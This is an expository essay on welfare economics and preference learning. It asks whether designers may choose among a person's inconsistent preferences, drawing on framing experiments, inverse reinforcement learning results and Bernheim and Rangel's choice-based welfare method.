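# Whether designers may choose which preferences a system serves when the evidence about those preferences is inconsistent

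## What inconsistent preference data are and what choice they force

Inconsistent preference data are choices or statements by one person that no single ranking of the options can reproduce. For example, someone might order a salad on Monday for Friday's lunch, then want pizza on Friday. This is a problem for anyone designing a policy or machine to serve people's preferences, because they need a single ranking to work from. Welfare economists, who judge policies by how far they satisfy preferences, encountered this problem when psychologists' experiments showed that choices shift with the wording of a question. Engineers now face it too when they build recommender systems and chatbots, which learn from clicks and ratings. Whether designers may choose which of the conflicting preferences to serve, and on what grounds, is a question for ethics and the theory of welfare.

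### Preferences, welfare and targets

A preference relation is one person's ranking of options. It is complete if the person ranks every pair, and transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and tea to water has a complete and transitive ranking of the three drinks. If they preferred water to tea instead, their preferences would form a cycle. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, repeat the usual argument against cycles, which is that a trader could charge this person a little for each swap, from water to coffee, coffee to tea and tea to water, until they had the drink they began with and less money. They treat invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference, as harder to give up than transitivity.

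Economists mostly work with revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a person chooses. If someone takes the train instead of the bus, the inference is that she prefers the train. A stated preference is one she reports in words, ratings or instructions, for example by telling a survey that she would rather cycle. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) criticise both in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. People choose with limited time and knowledge, and their answers to questions may be dishonest or depend on the phrasing.

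Welfare means how well a person's life goes for them. A patient who declines an injection because she fears needles and then falls ill got what she chose but lost welfare. Standard welfare economics rules out this difference between choice and welfare by assuming that choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking and that satisfying this ranking is the measure of welfare. In *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) drop that assumption. They use one observable ranking for what a person chooses in a given context and an unobservable one, the "normative preference", for what the person ought to satisfy to do best.

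A system's target is the ranking or score it is designed to satisfy or maximise, and the designer is whoever sets that target, whether an engineer, a company, a policymaker, or an economist doing a welfare analysis. A music service that maximises minutes of listening has a different target from one that maximises star ratings, even if both hold the same records about the same listener. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system, including a person's instructions, their revealed preferences, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, and their well-being. He doubts that revealed preferences deserve authority, because people choose harmful things out of ignorance or addiction, and people used to deprivation learn to want less.

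A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as wording or time of day, that changes the choice but that somebody judges irrelevant to how good the options are. Rain makes people take umbrellas, but nobody calls it a frame, because it makes umbrellas more useful. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give the case of a politician whose team artificially inflates his visibility on social media, which sways a voter without the voter's knowledge. The theorist judges that visibility has no bearing on how good the candidate is, so it counts as a frame, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev concede that the voter may disagree. A designer who calls somebody's choices inconsistent has therefore already judged what matters to that person.

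### How one person's data come to conflict

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which they gave to students at two universities. In the problem, an unusual disease would kill 600 people, and two programmes could combat it. One group of 152 students read the outcomes described as gains. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as losses, with 400 people dying under the sure option, and only 22% chose it.

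No student answered both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual student was inconsistent. But 72% took the sure option under one wording and 78% took the gamble under the other. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of such people (72 + 78 − 100) would switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed. The *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which covers 42 countries for this problem, provides a more reliable comparison because the researchers assigned the wording at random. There, 66.2% took the sure option in the gain wording and 36.5% in the loss wording, so by the same calculation the minimum who would switch is about 30%.

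One objection is that the two wordings may describe different outcomes. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The first outcome is then better than the second, so switching between them is consistent. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people who read the numbers as minimums showed the standard effect and people who read them as exact did not. It also describes the effect as highly replicable and small to moderate in size. The disease problem is therefore good evidence that wording affects choices, but weaker evidence that everyone whose choice changes is confused.

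Another problem from the 1981 article shows the conflict within individual respondents. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw each pair's combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair.

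In a preference reversal, people choose one option but rate another more highly. Experimenters offer two bets, one with a high payoff at a probability well below one half (the $-bet) and one with a smaller payoff at a much higher probability (the P-bet). Many people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. Few do the opposite, which suggests that the pattern is not just carelessness, since careless mistakes should go both ways. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* recounts that psychologists reported the pattern in 1971 and that the economists Grether and Plott brought it to other economists' attention in 1979. Their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, did so even though its experiments were designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics.

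The reversals persisted in those experiments. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, later found fewer of them when people valued a bet by naming an equivalent probability of winning instead of a sum of money. A model in which choice is partly random could account for the reversals under that method. Some of the conflict therefore comes from the format of the question and some from randomness in people's choices. A designer can still get different rankings of the same two bets from the same person by asking for prices instead of choices.

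Preferences are time-inconsistent when someone's ranking of options changes as the moment of consumption arrives. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) followed 4,474 customers of an Australian DVD rental company over four months. Customers queued films for later, then chose what to watch now from up to three discs at home, with no late fees. Volunteers scored films on a scale from "should" (long-term benefit, as with documentaries) to "want" (short-term pleasure, as with action films). A given customer kept "should" films longer than "want" films. When the first of two films rented in a row was more of a "should" film than the second, the probability of returning them in reverse order rose by 1.3%, from a baseline rate of 12%.

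This is a small shift, and a person may have good reason to save a demanding film for the right evening. Milkman and colleagues reply that the extra delay shrank as customers gained experience, which we would not expect if the delay had been optimal all along. This supports calling the gap a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the mistake was ordering the documentary or putting off watching it.

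What users say they prefer can also conflict with what they do. A user may rate investigative journalism highly but click on celebrity gossip. Franklin and colleagues report that industry has widely dropped recommender systems that include users' ratings, because they are worse at predicting what users do. That test favours behavioural data, so a company that applies it has already chosen to give behaviour more weight than ratings.

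The inconsistency discussed here is within one person, which differs from disagreement between people. If Ana prefers jazz and Ben prefers rock, there is no contradiction, and designers have to work out how to be fair to both. If Ana gives both answers herself, they have to work out what would be good for her. Pooled data make the two problems hard to tell apart. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compares human judgements of chatbot answers collected in two formats: scores from 1 to 7 for single answers, and choices between two answers, with "equal" allowed. Across 500 comparisons, the formats disagreed about 59% of the time. In most of these cases one format gave a tie and the other favoured one answer; the formats favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of all comparisons. Thirteen annotators gave the scores and thirteen others made the choices, so differences between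 people may account for part of the gap. But when the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did both jobs, its scores and choices disagreed in 58% of some 42,000 comparisons, which suggests that the format itself has an effect, at least on a language model.

### One user, three activities

In a hypothetical case, a system suggests what a user might do with a free hour: read, watch a series, or watch short videos. Over several weeks, it offers the user each pair of activities 40 times, 10 in the morning and 30 in the evening. In the morning, the user always chooses reading over the other two activities, and a series over short videos. In the evening, the user always chooses a series over the other two, and short videos over reading.

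| Pair | Morning | Evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series against reading | Reading 10, series 0 | Series 30, reading 0 | Series 30, reading 10 |
| Videos against reading | Reading 10, videos 0 | Videos 30, reading 0 | Videos 30, reading 10 |
| Series against videos | Series 10, videos 0 | Series 30, videos 0 | Series 40, videos 0 |

The user's choices are consistent within the morning and within the evening, but no single ranking fits both. A designer who saw only the last column might treat the 20 choices of reading, 10 against each rival, as mistakes by someone who prefers series, then videos, then reading, and would not learn that they were all made before noon. The totals also depend on when the system offered the choices. If it had offered reading against each rival 30 times in the morning and 10 times in the evening, reading would have beaten both 30 to 10.

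These data may not be inconsistent. If a tired reader gets less out of a book, then reading in the evening is a worse activity than reading in the morning, and the user is responding to that difference. Time of day is then a relevant difference between the options, as rain would be, and not a frame. The data conflict only if the designer holds that the hour doesn't affect how good the activities are for the user.

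Suppose the designer does hold that. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find four principles in standard welfare economics, and the designer cannot keep all of them. Write C<sub>m</sub> and C<sub>e</sub> for the user's choice rankings in the morning and the evening, and N<sub>m</sub> and N<sub>e</sub> for the rankings that capture the user's welfare at those times. Choice context-independence is the factual assumption that C<sub>m</sub> = C<sub>e</sub>, which the table refutes. Consumer sovereignty makes the user the judge at every moment, so N<sub>m</sub> = C<sub>m</sub> and N<sub>e</sub> = C<sub>e</sub>. Normative context-independence requires one stable standard, so N<sub>m</sub> = N<sub>e</sub>. Since C<sub>m</sub> and C<sub>e</sub> differ, the last two principles cannot both hold, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev conclude that the theorist must pick one before working out anybody's welfare.

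A designer who keeps the principle of consumer sovereignty suggests reading in the morning and a series at night. This works as long as each decision applies to only one of those times, but it doesn't help the designer make a decision that affects both, such as which single subscription to renew.

Keeping the stable standard means finding one ranking for the whole day. Under the fourth principle, normative individualism, x can count as better than y only if the person chooses x over y in at least one context, and must count as better if the person chooses x over y in every context. Series must therefore rank above videos. The principle does not settle where reading ranks, so three rankings remain, with reading at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The ranking with reading in the middle does not match the user's behaviour in either the morning or the evening.

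### Paternalism, and three questions

If the designer ranks reading first and the system suggests it at nine in the evening, the user may complain of paternalism, which is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Means paternalism corrects how people pursue their own goals, while ends paternalism replaces those goals. Suppose the user has said that they want to finish a novel this month. Putting the novel first every evening for that reason is means paternalism, but it would be ends paternalism if the designer did it because they think novels are worthier than television. Franklin and colleagues describe "libertarian paternalism", a position associated with the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as guidance towards a person's own goals without coercion or material incentives, which makes it a form of means paternalism. The distinction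 is hard to apply when the user's goal is unclear. A user who goes thirty evenings without reading the novel may be failing at what they want, or may want it less than they said.

Whether designers may choose among conflicting preferences divides into three questions, and an answer to one leaves the others open.

The first is whether the data contain an answer. They do for series against videos, if we accept normative individualism, but not for reading, where another 400 offers on the same pattern would only repeat the split. Formal work by Armstrong and Mindermann, which Franklin and colleagues cite, shows more generally that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational that person is.

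The designer then needs a rule for deciding which preference to serve. The designer could count choices, which favours series, or trust the morning choices on the theory that the user is fresher then. The designer could also ask for the user's meta-preference, a preference about which of one's own preferences should guide action. Each option rests on a normative assumption, a premise about what is good for a person or what counts as an error, which observation alone cannot establish.

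The remaining question is who has the authority to set the rule. Gabriel asks who has the right to decide on the principles for AI systems in general, and on what basis. The question stays open even when the rule is good. A company that earns more from evening viewing might choose the evening ranking and be right about what suits this user, but the user could still object that the decision was not the company's to make.

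## Why the data cannot say which preference counts

Another year of records would not settle whether the user in the example is a keen reader who gives in to television at night or a television lover with high ambitions in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that an observer who knows everything a person would do still cannot work out what that person wants without assuming something about how they make decisions. The result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Most methods in the field assume that the agent always picks the best action, or usually does and sometimes errs at random. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and ask what observation alone can establish.

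### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

In this model, a person has a reward function, a policy and a planner. The reward function R scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The policy π lists the action the person takes in each situation. The planner p takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's intelligence, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

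In the example, the system offers three pairs of activities at two times of day, which makes six situations. The policy is the list of the user's six choices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so the observer can already predict every choice and would learn nothing by watching longer. The observer still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

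Any reward function is consistent with the user's choices, because for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The user could love short videos above everything else and still have made the 120 choices in the record, if their planner turns every goal into those same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

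Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of actions, so it doesn't matter which version a designer uses. Different reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough other environments. This method fails when the person's rationality is unknown. If the designer also records the user's choices at weekends and on holiday, the result is a longer policy, and the theorem still applies to it.

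A mistake about the reward function can lead to high regret. A policy's regret is the gap between the value it achieves under a reward function and the best achievable value: Reg(π, R) = V\*<sub>R</sub> − V<sup>π</sup><sub>R</sub>. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The bound follows from comparing the reward function R that has the widest gap between its best and worst policies with its reverse, −R. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

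Suppose the system must suggest either reading or a series for one evening, and the true score is 1 for one option and −1 for the other. A wrong suggestion scores 2 points less than the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average whichever option is better, which is half the maximum loss, and no method does better in the worst case. This bound doesn't show that the system is likely to do badly, because the reward function under which it does badly may be one that nobody would take seriously.

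### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

A scientist faced with many explanations would normally discard the absurd ones by preferring the simplest that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that here the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They construct three, which they call degenerate, and each fits any person whatsoever:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p<sub>π</sub>, 0). The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π regardless.
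- The greedy planner with a made-to-measure reward, (p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>). The reward is 1 for the action the person takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is whatever the person does.
- The anti-greedy planner with that reward reversed, (−p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub>). The reward is −1 for the action the person takes and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the lowest. The person always does what they like least.

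The table below applies them to the user with a free hour, and adds two explanations that a designer might actually believe.

| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user chooses | Better evening suggestion: reading or a series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Makes the recorded choices whatever the goal | Neither |
| Greedy | Whatever they pick in each situation | Picks the best option | Series |
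| Anti-greedy | Whatever they turn down in each situation | Picks the worst option | Reading |
| Evening lapse | Reading, then series, then videos | Follows the ranking, but puts reading last in the evening | Reading |
| Morning ambition | Series, then videos, then reading | Follows the ranking, but puts reading first in the morning | Series |

All five reproduce the record exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure their simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying the planner p in a compatible pair to its reward function R produces the behaviour π, and this step takes only a little extra code. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some small constant c, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines to the behaviour, such as an instruction to score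 the chosen action 1 and pick the highest score, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

A sensible pair of planner and reward function cannot be much simpler than that, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex. To describe someone's real biases, it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the strength of both effects. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

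Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity leaves a serious ambiguity. Every sensible pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite goals and the planner reverses the sign of every reward function. The two reversals cancel out, so the mirror image predicts the same behaviour, and writing it down takes only a couple of extra symbols. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. It also doesn't help a designer choose between the explanations they would take seriously, evening lapse and morning ambition, because each consists of one ranking and one exception.

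### Ways round the result

The length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language used the single character 0 for the sensible pair and needed an enormous program for every other pair, the simplest explanation in that language would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can express operations such as reversing a sign. Their result is partly informal, because defining a reasonable language is an old, unsolved problem. But the loophole is of little use to designers, who would need to know which pair is sensible before they could choose a language that makes it short.

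Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring a simple reward function favours the one that is zero everywhere, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner about as simple as before. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other odd pairs would meet this requirement, and see no principled reason for it beyond the wish to escape the theorem.

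Looking at how a person reaches a decision is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposite, but either would lead her to call. An observer who could see whether Alice was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which goal she has.

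The observer would first need to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard that as a hard problem in itself. In the free-hour case, a brain scan might show that the user is tired at nine in the evening, but it would not show whether tiredness hides what is good for them or changes it.

Asking the user doesn't avoid the problem either, because their answers are also behaviour that we need a planner to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

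Yet people constantly judge one another's rationality and often agree. We readily believe that a friend who keeps missing trains doesn't want to miss them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation.

People do not always agree on how to explain behaviour or which choice is rational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who relies on a widely shared assumption is at least not imposing a private opinion, but reasonable people could easily disagree about the user's case.

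### Building in particular biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a method that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together by assuming in advance what form the biases can take. One such form is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

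Their model also distinguishes naive agents, who don't foresee such changes of mind, from sophisticated agents, who do. In a simple grid world, a naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, which leads past a donut shop, and goes into the donut shop instead. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

In the main test by Evans and colleagues, an agent goes to a donut shop in two episodes out of three and takes the long route to a café in the other. If the agent's preferences are assumed to be consistent over time, the best inference is that it prefers donuts and that the detour was random. Their model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. They showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% also inferred a preference for the café. So an observer should not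 always conclude that someone prefers the option they choose most often. For the user who picked a series over reading 30 times out of 40, the totals alone are weak evidence of a preference for the series.

The experiment supports only a modest conclusion about which option the agent really prefers. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so the human judges may have been evenly split. The 0.59 figure depends on the modellers' prior beliefs, and rises if they consider large random errors less likely. Most importantly, the model equates preference with undiscounted value. The data can show whether a nearby donut tempts the agent, but the model treats that temptation as a bias from the start. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that learning preferences this way "requires us to build in assumptions", and they say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority. In the free-hour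 case, a designer will infer that the user prefers reading if they allow only for a bias against reading in the evening, but that the user prefers series if they allow only for a bias towards reading in the morning.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn people's biases, with separate steps for learning how people behave and what they want. Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this attempt met significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an earlier version of Shah and colleagues' paper, describe it as promising. In that version, the planner begins close to noisy rationality, meaning that better actions are more likely, and then adapts to fit a person with systematic biases. This starting point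 is itself an assumption about how rational people are.

No model of a person will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong one can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward function. They concentrate on three models, one in which people always act optimally and two in which people are noisily rational. In one of the noisily rational models, the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions.

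Skalse and Abate prove that this model still identifies the best actions if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. This condition allows a lot of bias, whereas the model that assumes optimal behaviour allows no error at all. But the free-hour user does not meet the condition under any ranking that ignores the time of day. If reading is better than a series, the user picks the worse option every evening, and if a series is better, they do so every morning.

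Mistakes about how people discount the future do more damage. Suppose the user values tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's. A reward function could then include a bonus of 90 points for starting a novel and a penalty of 100 points the next day without affecting behaviour, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the data cannot rule it out. But if the designer uses that reward function with a discount factor of 0.95, starting a novel carries a net penalty of 5 points (90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5), and larger bonuses and penalties would produce larger errors. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three models, even a slight error in the discount factor or in the account of what actions lead to removes any guarantee of finding the best behaviour.

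They also find that if the model of the person is correct, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the designer uses the reward function in the environment where the system learned it. It can do harm elsewhere, for example if the designer learns from suggestions for a free hour and then uses the result to decide which subscription to renew. These results concern what a designer can guarantee, and many actual errors will be smaller. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, more accurate models of people reduced the error in the inferred rewards. Better psychology is therefore useful, and it can show that the user chooses differently when tired, but a designer still has to decide whether to call that an error.

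### Four axioms that agree until choices depend on context

The economists' version of the problem begins with people whose choices deserve some trust. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev state their four principles as axioms about contexts, meaning sets of circumstances that the theorist considers irrelevant to welfare. As before, C is the person's choice ranking and N is their welfare ranking, here for any context c.

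| Axiom | Requirement | For the free-hour user |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | N<sub>c</sub> ranks x above y only if the person chooses x over y in some context, and must do so if they choose x over y in all contexts | Series above videos; reading left open |
| Choice context-independence | C<sub>c</sub> = C<sub>d</sub> for all contexts c and d | False |
| Normative context-independence | N<sub>c</sub> = N<sub>d</sub> for all contexts c and d | One ranking for the whole day |
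| Consumer sovereignty | N<sub>c</sub> = C<sub>c</sub> for every context c | One ranking for the morning and another for the evening |

If choice context-independence is true and we accept normative individualism, the remaining two axioms, consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence, follow. Someone who chooses x over y in one context does so in every context, so normative individualism requires N<sub>c</sub> to rank x above y in every context. This holds for every pair of options, so N<sub>c</sub> = C<sub>c</sub>, as consumer sovereignty requires. Because the choice ranking C<sub>c</sub> is the same in every context, the welfare ranking N<sub>c</sub> is too, which is normative context-independence.

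Under these conditions, economists could disagree about why choices matter and still agree about everyone's welfare. One might respect choices because people are the best judges of their own good, and another because choices happen to track a stable standard, but both would compute the same ranking. The disagreement matters once choices depend on context, because consumer sovereignty then conflicts with normative context-independence, as it does for the free-hour user.

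One response, from the economist Robert Sugden, is to keep consumer sovereignty and give up the single standard. He also gives up measuring welfare, and asks instead whether institutions give people opportunities to get what they want at the time. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that this leaves him with little to say about addicts who wish they could stop, or shoppers whom marketing influences without their knowledge. Thaler and Sunstein keep the single standard and allow that choices can be mistaken, but the axiom only requires that one ranking exist and doesn't identify it. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by using only the choices that nothing in the data contradicts, which leaves them with nothing to say about the rest.

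Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty in the published version of their argument, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026). On their view, a choice can settle what is good for someone only if they know about the irrelevant features that influence it. This would disqualify the vote of somebody who didn't realise that a politician's inflated visibility had swayed them. It does little to settle which of the free-hour user's preferences counts, because that user knows what time it is. Knowledge also isn't enough to make a choice authoritative, since a person who gives in to a craving may know exactly what is happening.

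Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest treating contexts as voters. Combining the two rankings is then like combining votes in an election, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem becomes relevant. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the rule respects unanimity, ranks each pair of options only by how the voters rank that pair, and lets no single voter always decide.

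The last condition is less compelling within one person than between people. Nobody is disenfranchised if a designer always trusts the user's rested judgement over their tired judgement. But the designer then needs a reason to think the rested judgement is better, and the rankings don't contain one. Counting choices instead would give evening choices more weight simply because the system made more offers then.

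### What the two results have in common

In both arguments, behaviour alone does not determine welfare, and inferring welfare from behaviour requires a theory of error. The axioms translate roughly into claims about planners and rewards. Consumer sovereignty corresponds to the greedy pair, in which whatever the user picks is best in that situation. Normative context-independence means that the reward function does not depend on the time of day. Normative individualism rules out planners that make the same mistake in every context, and therefore the anti-greedy pair. In the free-hour case, the last two axioms together reduce an unlimited range of reward functions to the three rankings that place series above videos.

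The two arguments differ in how much they assume. Armstrong and Mindermann assume no connection between wanting and doing, so even perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about goals. The user chose a series over short videos all 40 times, but under their theorem the user could still prefer the videos. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev rule this out by accepting normative individualism, and the conflict they describe arises only when choices vary with context. Their argument is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about bizarre minds because it applies to ordinary people whom everyone regards as mostly sensible.

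But normative individualism is a substantial assumption too. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If that person would smoke in every context, including those nobody has observed, the axiom implies that smoking is better for them than not smoking. If they would refuse a cigarette in even one context, the axiom does not settle which is better. A designer who has seen the smoker only at home and at work cannot know whether such a context exists.

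A system that turns inconsistent choices into a target must therefore rely on at least one normative assumption, stated or not. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a system infer the rest from data. Neither result shows who should supply those assumptions. The designer could decide that evening choices are lapses, the user could decide this about themselves, or the designer could adopt whatever most people would say about such a case. Defenders of paternalism sometimes argue that somebody has to choose anyway. The free-hour system does have to suggest something at nine in the evening, so some assumption is unavoidable, but that doesn't give the designer the authority to pick it.

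## Counting only the choices that are never contradicted

A designer can learn from inconsistent choices without resolving every conflict in them. In the free-hour case, a series can rank above short videos even if it remains unclear where reading ranks. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) turn this idea into a general method for welfare economics in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. The designer first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. Among the remaining choices, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

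### Options and the conditions of choice

The method starts from generalised choice situations, written (X, d), where X is the set of options on offer and d is the frame, which Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition. For example, a choice between reading and a series, offered in the evening, is the situation ({reading, series}, evening). C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X under d.

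Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what belongs in d by asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which a person decides is an ancillary condition, because it no longer applies once a planner decides for them. Hunger, however, counts as relevant to welfare.

By this test, the hour of the day is a doubtful ancillary condition in the free-hour case. The user chooses in the evening how to spend that evening, and will be just as tired if the system chooses instead. The hour would be a clearer example if the user decided what to do at nine at night once at breakfast and again at nine. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people will draw the line in different places, and their method works wherever it is drawn. Suppose, as before, that the designer judges the hour irrelevant.

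### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel call the situations that remain after the first step the welfare-relevant domain. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y in any situation in that domain where both are available, so that y ∉ C(X, d) for every such situation (X, d).

The free-hour record contains only choices between two activities. Suppose that the user would choose reading in the morning and a series in the evening if offered all three activities at once. If the designer discards nothing, series P\* videos. Reading is unranked against both, because the user picks it over both in the morning and over neither in the evening.

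An option survives in a set if nothing else in the set ranks above it. When all three activities are available, reading and series survive, and videos do not.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* has no cycles under two assumptions. The domain must include every finite set of options under at least one condition, and the person must choose something in every situation. Suppose there were a cycle, with series above videos, videos above reading and reading above series. A person offered all three could not choose videos because a series is available, or reading because videos are available, or a series because reading is available. They would choose nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. Without cycles, every finite set has at least one option with no other option in the set above it.

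The proof depends on knowing what people choose from larger sets. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a when offered pairs, but chooses a when offered all three. A designer who saw only the pairs would find a cycle. The choice from all three removes the cycle, because the person has chosen a when c was available, so a and c are left unranked.

P\* also never overrules a choice within the domain, meaning it never ranks another available option above the one the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs. If a criterion ranks x above y and P\* does not, the person chose y in some situation where x was available, and the criterion overrules that choice. For example, ranking reading above a series would overrule every evening choice of a series over reading. A criterion that ranked nothing would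 also overrule nothing, but it would omit the comparison between series and videos.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) shows that P\* is the only relation that has no cycles, respects unambiguous choices, and never ranks anything above a choice that survived the first step. He defends the last condition by arguing that the designer should already have removed every identifiable mistake. Critics who suspect that unidentified mistakes remain can reject that condition, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

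For the free-hour user, P\* ranks one option above another exactly when the morning and evening rankings both do. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* is the same as unanimity whenever choices under each condition follow a consistent ranking and every set of options can occur under every condition. If we treat the two times of day as voters, this rule can meet all three of Arrow's conditions because it doesn't have to produce a complete ranking.

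The number of choices on each side makes no difference. Bernheim and Rangel consider following whatever a person usually chooses, but object that there is no neutral way to count situations, since anyone can split one situation into many. They also point out that the person may decide best in a rare situation.

But if the ranking ignores frequency, a single accidental choice of videos over a series, treated as deliberate, would leave the two unranked. If the user tapped the wrong option 1% of the time, the chance of making this mistake at least once in 40 offers would be about 33% (1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>). A designer therefore needs to estimate what the user would choose in each situation, as economists usually do, which requires a model of random error.

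### Which choices to discard

The designer first removes choices that do not merit deference. Bernheim says that a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would otherwise have chosen another available option. He calls this kind of misunderstanding characterisation failure.

He illustrates this with Norma, who chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her choice was a mistake if she would have picked the red box after another look, but if she likes pears better than apples anyway, she made the right choice for the wrong reason.

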